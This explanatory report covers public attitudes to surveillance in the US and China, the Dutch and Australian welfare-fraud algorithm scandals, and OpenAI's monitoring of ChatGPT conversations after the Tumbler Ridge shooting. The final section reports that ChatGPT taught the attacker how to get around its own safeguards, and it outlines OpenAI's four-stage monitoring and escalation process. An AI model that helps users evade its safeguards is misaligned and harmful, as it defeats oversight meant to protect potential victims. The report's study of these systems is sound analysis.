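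This is the most direct evidence against the idea that disclosure by itself makes surveillance unpopular, but information may still matter. Most Americans had already heard of the programmes, so they may have learned little from a description of them. Knowledge and support could also be uncorrelated because details of the surveillance alarmed some people and reassured others.

Pew's results are broadly consistent with the idea that acceptance of surveillance depends on who is watched. Between June 2013 and January 2014, approval fell from 60% to 43% among black respondents and from 60% to 40% among Hispanic respondents, but only from 44% to 39% among white respondents. Black and Hispanic respondents may have seen their own communities as likely targets. Party may also account for some of the drop, since both groups lean Democratic and approval fell by 12 points among Democrats.

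People's views of the programme were also closely related to their beliefs about how the government used the data. In July 2013, 71% of those who thought it used the data only to investigate terrorism approved of the programme, compared with 43% of those who thought it had other purposes. Even among those who thought the government had listened to their own calls or read their emails, 40% supported the programme. These correlations are difficult to interpret because people who already like a programme are more ready to believe that it is well run (the affect heuristic).

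### What people stopped reading and saying

Surveys of support can miss changes in behaviour. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013 and found a 20% fall, according to The Intercept (2016). Reading these articles is lawful, but the readers who stayed away had reason to do so. In the survey by Shelton and colleagues, 65% of Americans thought it was acceptable for the government to monitor people who typed words like "explosives" into a search engine.

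Penney measured page views, so his results don't depend on people accurately remembering or predicting their own conduct. But page views don't show who stayed away or why. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, may have drawn unusually many readers to articles on terrorism, in which case part of the later fall in views was a return to normal.

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, tested whether surveillance discourages people from speaking. Some participants in her online experiment read a reminder that the government could intercept their online activity. They then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said whether they would comment on, share or like it. The reminder made some people less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. According to Reason (2016), the effect depended on whether people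 regarded the surveillance as necessary.

The people who became quieter were those who accepted surveillance. Stoycheff emphasised that even people who say they have "nothing to hide" experienced a chilling effect (Social Science Space, 2016). If this finding is right, surveillance can harm people who accept it by discouraging them from expressing an opinion, and a poll would record only their acceptance.

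But the experiment was small. One outlet gives its size as 255 people and the other as 224. The finding depends on dividing them by what they read, whether they approved of surveillance and what they thought others believed, so some groups must have been tiny. Festic, Buchi and colleagues found more recent support for a chilling effect in an experiment on the monitoring of people's data, which followed a representative sample over time. Exposure made people less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things about themselves online. But people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less, which suggests that the effect does not simply build up.

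Americans also reported changing their habits. Shelton and colleagues surveyed 475 adults in the winter of 2014–15, by which time 87% had heard at least a little about the programmes. Of those, 34% had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, and 13% had avoided using certain terms online. A quarter had changed their use of email, search engines, social media or phones at least somewhat, and the share was 38% among those who had heard a lot. These figures may be too high, because fewer than a third of the 1,537 people invited to join the panel completed this survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in privacy.

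People who did nothing did not always approve. More than half thought it would be difficult to find tools that would make them more private. The public response to the leaks was muted in Britain, whose intelligence agencies worked closely with the NSA. *The advent of surveillance realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017) attributes this to resignation, as people who neither understood nor controlled what happened to their data came to regard surveillance as inevitable.

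### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local schemes. There is no single national score for every citizen, although foreign reports often describe one. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make companies, officials and individuals more trustworthy, largely by sharing records of misconduct between agencies. Much of it concerns businesses, including whether they pay taxes and meet safety rules. The courts run the best-known blacklist for individuals. It names people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, and bars them from buying plane tickets or high-speed train seats.

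The myth of a national score comes mainly from pilot schemes in some cities, which added or deducted points for residents' behaviour, and from Sesame Credit, a private company's voluntary scoring service separate from the government's system. Most of the official system relies on ordinary record-keeping and uses little AI.

Most Chinese citizens rarely encounter the social credit system, though someone on a blacklist may notice it when a ticket purchase fails. Surveys have found high public support for the system. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) suspected that this was partly because people did not know the authorities could use it for repression. Digital repression targets particular people, and others see little of it, while state media praise the system and censors remove criticism.

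They ran a field experiment on 750 university students in three Chinese regions. Telling students about the system's repressive potential significantly reduced their support, but emphasising its role in keeping social order did not increase it. The most likely reason is that the students already knew the government's arguments for the system. The researchers also found that people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more than people who had learned about it elsewhere. This fits their explanation, but it may also be because people who trust the government choose to follow state media.

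Public support also depends on which behaviour the system monitors. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China’s social credit system*, surveyed 1,600 people in China and randomly varied whether they read a Western or a Chinese account of the system. The Western account reduced support when it said that the system monitored social behaviour, but made no difference when it said that the system monitored financial behaviour. Its critical tone alone therefore does not explain the drop in support. People may have considered a record of unpaid debts reasonable whichever account they read.

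### Revealing monitoring and repression

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, distinguished between disclosing that the state watches people and disclosing that it uses what it learns to punish them. In spring 2023 they surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, mostly young, drawn from two pools. Everyone read that cameras helped to catch criminals and that "health codes", phone apps that rated people's infection risk, had helped to control Covid-19, and one group read nothing more.

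The monitoring message added that the state could now collect and analyse information about citizens' daily activities. The repression message described real cases from Chinese state media of the authorities using health codes to stop people withdrawing money from their bank accounts and cameras to watch property owners who were jointly defending their rights. A final group read both messages. The table shows average support for four measures on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), and the change in support that each message caused.

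| Measure | Average support | Monitoring message | Repression message | Both messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phones' location | 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Monitoring phone use | 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the monitoring message's effect on support for cameras in public places. That message mentions no injury or misuse, so its effect on the other three measures is good evidence that learning about surveillance can reduce support even when people learn nothing new about harm. The effect is small, however, and the messages together explain less than 2% of the variation in people's answers.

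The repression message had a slightly larger effect than the monitoring message on every measure. Chen and Zhan suggest that people were already used to monitoring but knew less about repression. The differences are so small that they could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that news of repression has a larger effect.

The type of surveillance affected support far more than either message did. Average support was more than a point lower for monitoring phone use than for cameras in public places, a gap about four times the largest effect of any message. The cameras were the most popular of the four measures, although they are the easiest to see. People can't see their phones being monitored, but they objected to it once a question described it. The order of support matches how much each measure reveals about a person, and is the opposite of what visibility alone would predict.

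Memories of the pandemic may have influenced the results. The largest drop was for location tracking, which the authorities had used to restrict people's movements until a few months before the survey. Members of the Communist Party were less supportive of cameras than other people, perhaps because they knew more about how officials used them.

### Emotions and personal targets

Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), studied how disclosure makes people feel. In the summer of 2023, they asked 4,507 people in China to read a story about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. Some versions did not mention surveillance or censorship. Others described one or both, aimed either at everyone or at Xiao Zhang in particular. The participants then rated the emotions they would feel in the character's place.

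All eight versions that mentioned surveillance or censorship reduced positive emotions such as happiness and a sense of security. Negative emotions rose significantly in only three, all of which involved surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally. Surveillance aimed at everyone reduced positive emotions the least.

Guo and Kostka then estimated how much of the change in attitudes came about through emotion, by splitting the total effect of each version into two parts:

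total effect = effect through emotion + effect by any other route

The loss of positive emotions, such as feeling safe and content, accounted for an estimated 40% to 80% of the effect, while the rise in negative ones, such as anger and fear, accounted for 3% to 10%. But the researchers randomised only the stories, not the emotions. If general distrust of the government made people both less happy with the story and more critical of the policy, the method would overstate the role of emotion.

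The researchers also held 50 interviews in ten Chinese cities. One person saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by other people in the street. Another was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitored private conversations. The experiment and the interviews both suggest that people tolerate surveillance of a crowd more easily than surveillance of themselves.

### Whether respondents in China answer candidly

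People living under an authoritarian government may not admit that they oppose it, even in an anonymous survey. Guo and Kostka asked about attitudes to both Xiao Zhang's invented situation and the government's real policies. Answers about the real policies were on average 4.9% more favourable. Most of the stories had no statistically significant effect on these answers, although the same stories clearly made people more critical of the invented situation.

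Caution is one explanation, since criticising a policy in a story is safer than criticising the government. People may also have told themselves that the story did not apply to them, or an invented story may have been too weak to change their view of a system they had lived with for years. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it is uncertain how far disclosure changes opinions of the real system.

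Comparing the two answers also misses people who were cautious in both. A list experiment can estimate their number. Researchers show one group a list of harmless statements and show another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the regime. Participants say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any particular statement. The share who agree with the sensitive statement is then

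average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

Comparing this share with the answers to a direct question shows how many people exaggerate their support. Guo and Kostka cite studies that estimate the exaggeration at 4% to 28%.

If all respondents were equally cautious in their answers, support would look too high in every group, but that would not explain why it fell among people who read about repression. Reading about repression may also make people more cautious, which is a more serious problem because the experiments would then underestimate how much it reduces support.

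Chen and Zhan measured caution by comparing how often each person answered "don't know" or "hard to say" to sensitive questions and to harmless ones. Accounting for this changed their results little. About half of the people who started the survey did not finish it, which could have distorted the results if the repression message had scared people away, but the four groups ended up almost equal in size, so there is no sign of this. Lack of candour is therefore a serious problem for estimates of how many Chinese people support surveillance, but a smaller one for the finding that disclosure reduces support.

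### Why the two countries may differ

Information about surveillance increased opposition in the Chinese experiments but not in the American ones. Prior knowledge is one likely reason. Snowden's leaks had been in the news for years, and most Americans had heard of them. Chinese state media mostly present surveillance as protection against crime, so a description of its repressive use was more likely to be new to participants there.

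Trust in government affects opinion in both countries. Americans' trust depends partly on which party is in power, so the same disclosure can reassure some people and alarm others. In China, Chen and Zhan found that political trust was associated with support for all four measures, most strongly for the two that involved phones. Citizens who trust the government therefore have more to reconsider when they learn that officials have used a health code to keep people from their savings.

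People in both countries distinguish between surveillance of themselves and surveillance of others. Shelton and colleagues found that 57% of Americans thought it unacceptable for their government to monitor US citizens' communications, but 54% accepted monitoring of foreign citizens and 82% accepted monitoring of suspected terrorists. Empathy for the targets is a natural source of opposition among Americans who assume the targets are other people, as Valentino and colleagues found. The Chinese stories that named a person much like the reader removed the assumption that the targets are other people.

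The content of a disclosure may matter more than the country where it is made. Valentino and colleagues told Americans about surveillance practices, while most of the Chinese experiments told people how the state could use surveillance against them. Guo and Kostka cite a study by Karpa and Rochlitz in which learning about the potential misuse of digital government tools reduced support for them in Russia, Turkey, Germany and the United States. If Americans also turn against a system when they learn how officials could misuse it, the main difference is between learning that surveillance exists and learning what it can do to people. This distinction does not explain every result, because the monitoring message in China reduced support without mentioning misuse.

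## Welfare-fraud algorithms in the Netherlands and Australia

Welfare claimants usually cannot tell when software has marked them as suspicious. They see a stopped payment or a demand for money that looks like any other official letter. In the 2010s, such software helped the Dutch government ruin tens of thousands of families and helped the Australian government bill more than 400,000 people for debts it had no right to claim. There is no record of police facial recognition or licence-plate cameras causing harm on that scale.

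### How the Dutch model chose parents

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for some low earners. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so some parents have to repay a surplus. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the government policed the scheme much more harshly from 2011. A benefits scam in 2013, mentioned in The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, gave it another reason to look for fraud.

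In April 2013 the tax authority's benefits office started to use a risk-classification model. Amnesty International and a ministerial letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, describe how it worked:

1. The developers compared past applications that had turned out to be correct with ones that had not, to find features that the incorrect ones shared.
2. The model checked each new or changed application against several dozen of these risk factors. Each factor that applied added points, and the total was the risk score.
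3. Every month, before paying rent and childcare benefits, the office picked out the applications with the highest scores. It withheld payment until an official had reviewed them, and approved low-scoring applications automatically.
4. The official decided whether the parent was entitled to the money, without seeing which factors had produced the score.

The model was also self-learning, meaning it adjusted its scoring as new cases came in. This can entrench a bias. If officials check one group more often, they find more of that group's mistakes, and a model that learns from those results will give the group higher scores.

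One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and those without it got a higher score. The Dutch data protection regulator ruled in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority in December 2021. A later analysis, cited in a study published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), found that a second indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since lacking Dutch citizenship raised a parent's score.

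The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the institute found the tax authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks and enforcement. That figure covers all the authority's checks, including those that did not involve the model. The institute concluded that the evidence was enough to presume indirect discrimination. The benefits office must therefore prove in each complaint that it did not discriminate, according to the cabinet's response in Officiële bekendmakingen.

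### What happened to the families

Parents whose payments stopped had to send more evidence of their entitlement. When they asked what was wrong or missing, officials often did not answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the fees, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid. The sums could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.

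A second rule made this worse. The authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters and who either owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Parents with this finding on record could not repay in instalments. The thresholds affected poorer families most, because they received larger benefits and so had more to pay back. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes or jobs, fell ill or broke up.

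By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The first, quicker check had missed about a third of the recognised victims, whom officials identified only after examining their files in detail.

The average award was about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. These sums are a poor measure of what families lost, because about 60% of victims received exactly €30,000, the minimum, whatever their losses (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Compensation for distress is €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted.

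### What the model did, and what officials and the law did

Chermaine Leysner is one of the best-known victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens its account of the algorithm with a letter from the tax authority demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. But she received the letter in 2012, the year before the authority started using the algorithm, so the algorithm cannot have selected her.

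Officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

A simple calculation separates the three causes. The number of families ruined is roughly

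families checked × share with some mistake in their paperwork × share of those whom the rules ruin

The model influenced the first figure, especially which people it included. The law and the officials who applied it determined the third. Under a lenient rule, a parent with a missing signature would have signed the form and received the money a few weeks late, even if the model had chosen that parent for a bad reason. Under the harsh rule, choosing parents at random would still have ruined families, but it would have spread the damage more evenly. If the authority checked one group twice as often as others and its paperwork was no worse, that group would suffer twice its share.

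Amnesty International, which campaigns against such systems, calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair, and this seems right. The compensation figures do not distinguish between parents the model selected and those staff found in other ways, so it would be wrong to attribute all 43,753 cases to the model.

### SyRI and the ruling on secrecy

People often confuse the childcare model with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a separate system that social affairs officials devised in 2014 to detect benefit and tax fraud. SyRI combined personal data from many government agencies to list people who deserved investigation. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities had used it. They used it only in what they called problem neighbourhoods.

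Civil society groups sued the Dutch state in 2018, and The Hague District Court ruled for them on 5 February 2020 (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Article 8 of the convention protects private life. A state may intrude on private life for a good reason, such as catching fraud, but only if it strikes a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state refused to reveal the risk indicators, even to the court, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. According to Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020), this argument did not persuade the court. Without the indicators, a person on the list could not contest the result, and the judges could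 not rule out bias against poor people or migrants, or even verify the state's account of how simple the software was. The court held that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

The claimants therefore did not need to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly accused. They could challenge it because parliament had passed a law that openly authorised it. Parents could not challenge the childcare model in this way because they did not know it existed.

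### Robodebt

Australia's scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office records only annual income. The scheme's software used a method called income averaging, which divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that was higher than the income the person had reported, the department claimed it had overpaid them.

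Suppose, with simplified rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, that claimants can earn A$150 before losing any of it, and that they lose 50 cents for each dollar above that:

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 150)

A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. The work then ends, and she claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight.

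| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$975 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She has done nothing wrong, but she now owes A$5,525. To clear her name she has to find payslips that may be several years old. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

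Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,300 each. The government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Witnesses included mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission accepted that the scheme had caused great distress, though an inquiry cannot determine how far a debt notice caused a particular death.

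Robodebt was simple automation and involved no machine learning. It belongs in this section with the Dutch model because both matched or scored personal records in bulk to single people out for suspicion, and those people could rarely see how. Robodebt also shows that a wrong rule, applied automatically to hundreds of thousands of people, can cause harm on this scale without self-learning software.

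### From the first warnings to the end

| | Dutch childcare model | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Started | April 2013 | July 2015 |
| Wide attention | 2018 for the affair, 2019 for the model | End of 2016 |
| Time before wide attention | About five years | About 18 months |
| Last used | November 2019 | November 2019 |
| Time from wide attention to last use | One to two years | Almost three years |

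In both countries, the people who received the letters and their lawyers were the first to know that something was wrong. Four Dutch advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. These warnings concerned the rules and the officials, and the algorithm remained hidden. Journalists brought the affair to national attention, and the algorithm came to light in 2019, according to Politico.

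In 2020 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the tax authority had kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters for two decades. According to a copy of the Politico article in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score. The government did not publish the risk model until 26 November 2021, two years after its last use (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 2021).

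Even the decision to abandon the model had little to do with public objections to it. The office stopped using it in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen. Managers dropped it permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law.

Robodebt became controversial sooner, probably because it sent out demands in large numbers and outsiders could work out the arithmetic. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford says he warned about averaging in 2017, when he could hardly believe the department was doing it. Tribunals also ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department carried on. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the commission's findings, says that the scheme was under heavy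 public criticism by the end of 2016 and that the government persisted with it until November 2019. By then the government was facing a court challenge, which it later conceded.

Disclosure is not always enough to end a hidden system. Robodebt became notorious once it was disclosed, but it ended only after a legal defeat, as SyRI did.

Neither country's election results show that the public approved of the algorithms, because people vote on many issues. The Australian government won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running. Mark Rutte's Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare affair in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee had called the affair an unprecedented injustice. Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and the same four parties formed a new cabinet under him in January 2022. Interest in Robodebt was high by the time of the inquiry. Tasmanian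 Times' *Report* (2023) gives 686,161 viewers for the livestream of the hearings, though some people may have watched more than once.

Policy changed more slowly than public attention. Australia's robodebt commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In the Netherlands, the human rights institute issued a new test for risk profiling in January 2025, the interior minister told parliament in *Racisme en Discriminatie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. The Dutch cabinet hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, nine years after the affair became public.

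### What the public knows about welfare algorithms

The best survey evidence comes from Britain, which had no scandal over a welfare algorithm on this scale. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. In October and November 2024 they questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel. Everyone answered the same questions about eight uses of AI, and the table gives percentages for two of them.

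| | Police facial recognition | Assessing eligibility for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 90 | 18 |
| Thought it beneficial | 91 | 47 |
| Were concerned about it | 39 | 59 |

People were five times as likely to have heard of facial recognition as of the welfare software, but they were much more worried about the software once the survey had described it. This fits the prediction from the psychometric work that people would fear a hidden score more than a police van if they thought about both. It contradicts the simple claim that people dislike only the systems they notice.

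Unprompted opposition may still be greater for facial recognition. If people who had heard of each system were as concerned as everyone else, about 35% of the public would have known and worried about facial recognition (0.90 × 0.39), compared with about 11% for welfare software (0.18 × 0.59). The welfare figure is probably too high, because people who had heard of the software were more likely to think that its benefits outweighed their concerns, even after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other differences. This may be because many of them learned about it from official announcements, or because people who follow technology news tend to like technology.

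Concern about welfare software rose from 44% in the institutes' 2022–23 survey to 59% in the later one, while awareness hardly changed. News about the software is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Concern about the other uses of AI covered in both surveys rose too, so people may have become warier of AI in general. The two samples also differed somewhat, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

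The survey covered software that decides whether people qualify for benefits such as Universal Credit, and did not mention fraud. Respondents' main worries were that officials would rely too heavily on the software (60%) and that it would not take account of individual circumstances (60%). These worries closely match what went wrong in the Netherlands and Australia. A question about detecting fraud might have drawn more support, as questions about finding wanted criminals do for facial recognition.

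### Prejudice, small numbers or invisibility

Critics of the invisibility explanation plausibly argue that the public pays little attention to welfare algorithms because it thinks badly of claimants. The royal commission gave this some support. Its report, quoted at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), contrasts seeing income support as something many citizens need at some point with seeing claimants as a burden, and criticises politicians for encouraging the second view. In the Netherlands, many victims belonged to minorities, and a parliamentary answer from the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house, cites a news report that most affected parents had a migration background. American research on the Snowden leaks also found that empathy for other groups predicted opposition to surveillance much better than knowledge did.

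The British survey suggests that prejudice against claimants is not the whole explanation. People were more concerned about welfare software than about police cameras, which they might meet on any high street, and this would be surprising if most of them did not care what happens to claimants. Far more people expressed concern than could have been claimants worried for themselves. Still, ticking "concerned" in a survey takes little effort and does not show that anyone would protest. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Artificial intelligence*, that views on AI depend partly on political values, so the average may hide people who are quite content for software to check claimants.

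Prejudice against the victims seems to explain what happens after disclosure better than it explains the silence before. Dutch childcare benefits go only to parents who work or study, whom politicians find hard to portray as idle, and the affair brought down a cabinet within about three years of becoming a national scandal. Many of Robodebt's targets had been unemployed or on student support, and the scheme continued through almost three years of public criticism. Two countries with different courts and parties cannot settle the matter, and the many Dutch victims from minorities count against the idea that the public sympathised only with people like themselves. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if harm is discovered late because it is invisible, and contempt for the victims then delays the remedy.

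The other objection, that few people are affected, fails if it refers to the number of people harmed. Robodebt wrongly billed about one Australian in 60, while facial recognition in England has few documented victims, yet nine in ten Britons have heard of it. The objection is stronger if it refers to how many people can imagine being a target. Almost everyone walks down a high street, but most adults do not expect to claim income support. In the survey, people on low incomes were less favourable than others to most uses of AI, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. The welfare software concerned 71% of Black respondents, compared with 59% of the public. The people with most reason to expect a wrong decision seem to worry more, but there are fewer of them, and they have less influence over what becomes news.

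### Amsterdam's model, disclosed in advance

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures by building a fraud model publicly. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, which used 15 pieces of data to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. It published a description in the Algoritmeregister, a public register of government algorithms, before it knew whether the system would work. According to the bias analysis in that entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, including nationality and country of birth.

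*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports on an investigation of the city's welfare-fraud algorithm, carried out with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and Trouw. After a public records request, the city gave the journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had judged real applicants. The first version had shown bias in testing, so the city adjusted it. The new version still showed some bias on live applications, including against women, according to a summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective, and scrapped it.

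The outcome was much better than in the childcare affair. The city itself found the fault in a limited pilot, without a scandal or a lawsuit. But disclosure alone probably does not explain this. The city, mindful of the affair, also tested for bias, ran a trial before full use and was willing to stop. An agency could publish a description of its model without doing any of these things. Public pressure does not appear to have decided the matter either, which suggests that openness helped mainly by committing officials to standards that they, and later the journalists, could use to check the results.

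Sweden's social insurance agency kept its fraud-detection model to itself. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed that the model was disproportionately flagging some groups for investigation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the data protection regulator became involved in June 2025 and the agency stopped using the model. Both models ended, but the Swedish one was already in routine use on claimants when outsiders found the problem.

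After Amsterdam scrapped its model, staff again decided which welfare claimants to investigate. The city's own analysis had suggested that this process treated most groups less equally than the model did. The pilot showed that the model was biased too, so the analysis may have been too optimistic about it. But journalists cannot request the code behind a caseworker's hunches, and any bias in them is even harder for claimants to see.

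## Monitoring of ChatGPT conversations after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Chatbot users cannot see the software that scans their conversations, just as welfare claimants cannot see their fraud scores. In Canada this monitoring became a national issue in February 2026, after a mass shooting by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had already banned. Most of the criticism was that OpenAI had not passed the attacker's messages to the police, rather than that it had read them.

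### How OpenAI monitors conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT looks for users who may be planning violence. The process has roughly four stages:

1. Software scans what users type and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, as well as AI models that reason about a conversation and blocklists.
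2. When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation, its context and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. A small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

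OpenAI discloses most cases that lead to a penalty, including bans for violence, only to the user. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), American law generally requires technology companies to get a judge's permission before revealing private conversations, except for child-exploitation images and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The emergency exception allows a company to warn the police about a violent user but does not oblige it to.

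OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests for data from governments. Neither figure measures how often OpenAI itself told the police that a user might be planning violence.

Few users seem to know much about any of this. CyberInsider reports that in a survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, only 25% of people knew that courts or police might be able to subpoena chatbot records. Before the shooting, OpenAI had mentioned its police referrals in the middle of a long blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes an angry reaction. People who post angrily online are a poor sample of users, but they complained that OpenAI reported too much, whereas the complaint after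 the shooting was that it had reported too little.

### The banned account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning".

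On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). OpenAI told the police about the banned account only after the attack. Once her name was public, it also found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

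The software had therefore worked in June, and OpenAI staff decided not to call the police. The company's rule at the time required an imminent threat. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that staff could refer someone to the police even if the person had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June account.

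According to the letter, written 16 days after the shooting, this work began "several months ago". So OpenAI seems to have begun loosening its rule before the attack without applying the new version to accounts it had already banned. In March, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked the company to apply it to those accounts too. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its software is.

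Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. To prevent it, the police would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act, and do something whose effect lasted until the following February.

Changes to ChatGPT itself might also have helped. In September an American journalist revealed some of the conversations, and Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. OpenAI can fix that by changing what the chatbot will say, without sending anyone's messages to the police.

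Monitoring detected a warning sign before the eight deaths but failed to prevent them. The deaths therefore count as a reason for more monitoring, whereas a wrongful arrest or an unlawful debt can be a harm done by surveillance. Harm from the monitoring itself is much harder to find on record, as with other hidden systems. Leaks are the better-documented danger. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites the chatbot provider WotNot, which accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024. To let staff review conversations, a company has to store them in a form staff can read, at least for a time, and other people may then read them too.

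### What Canadians wanted

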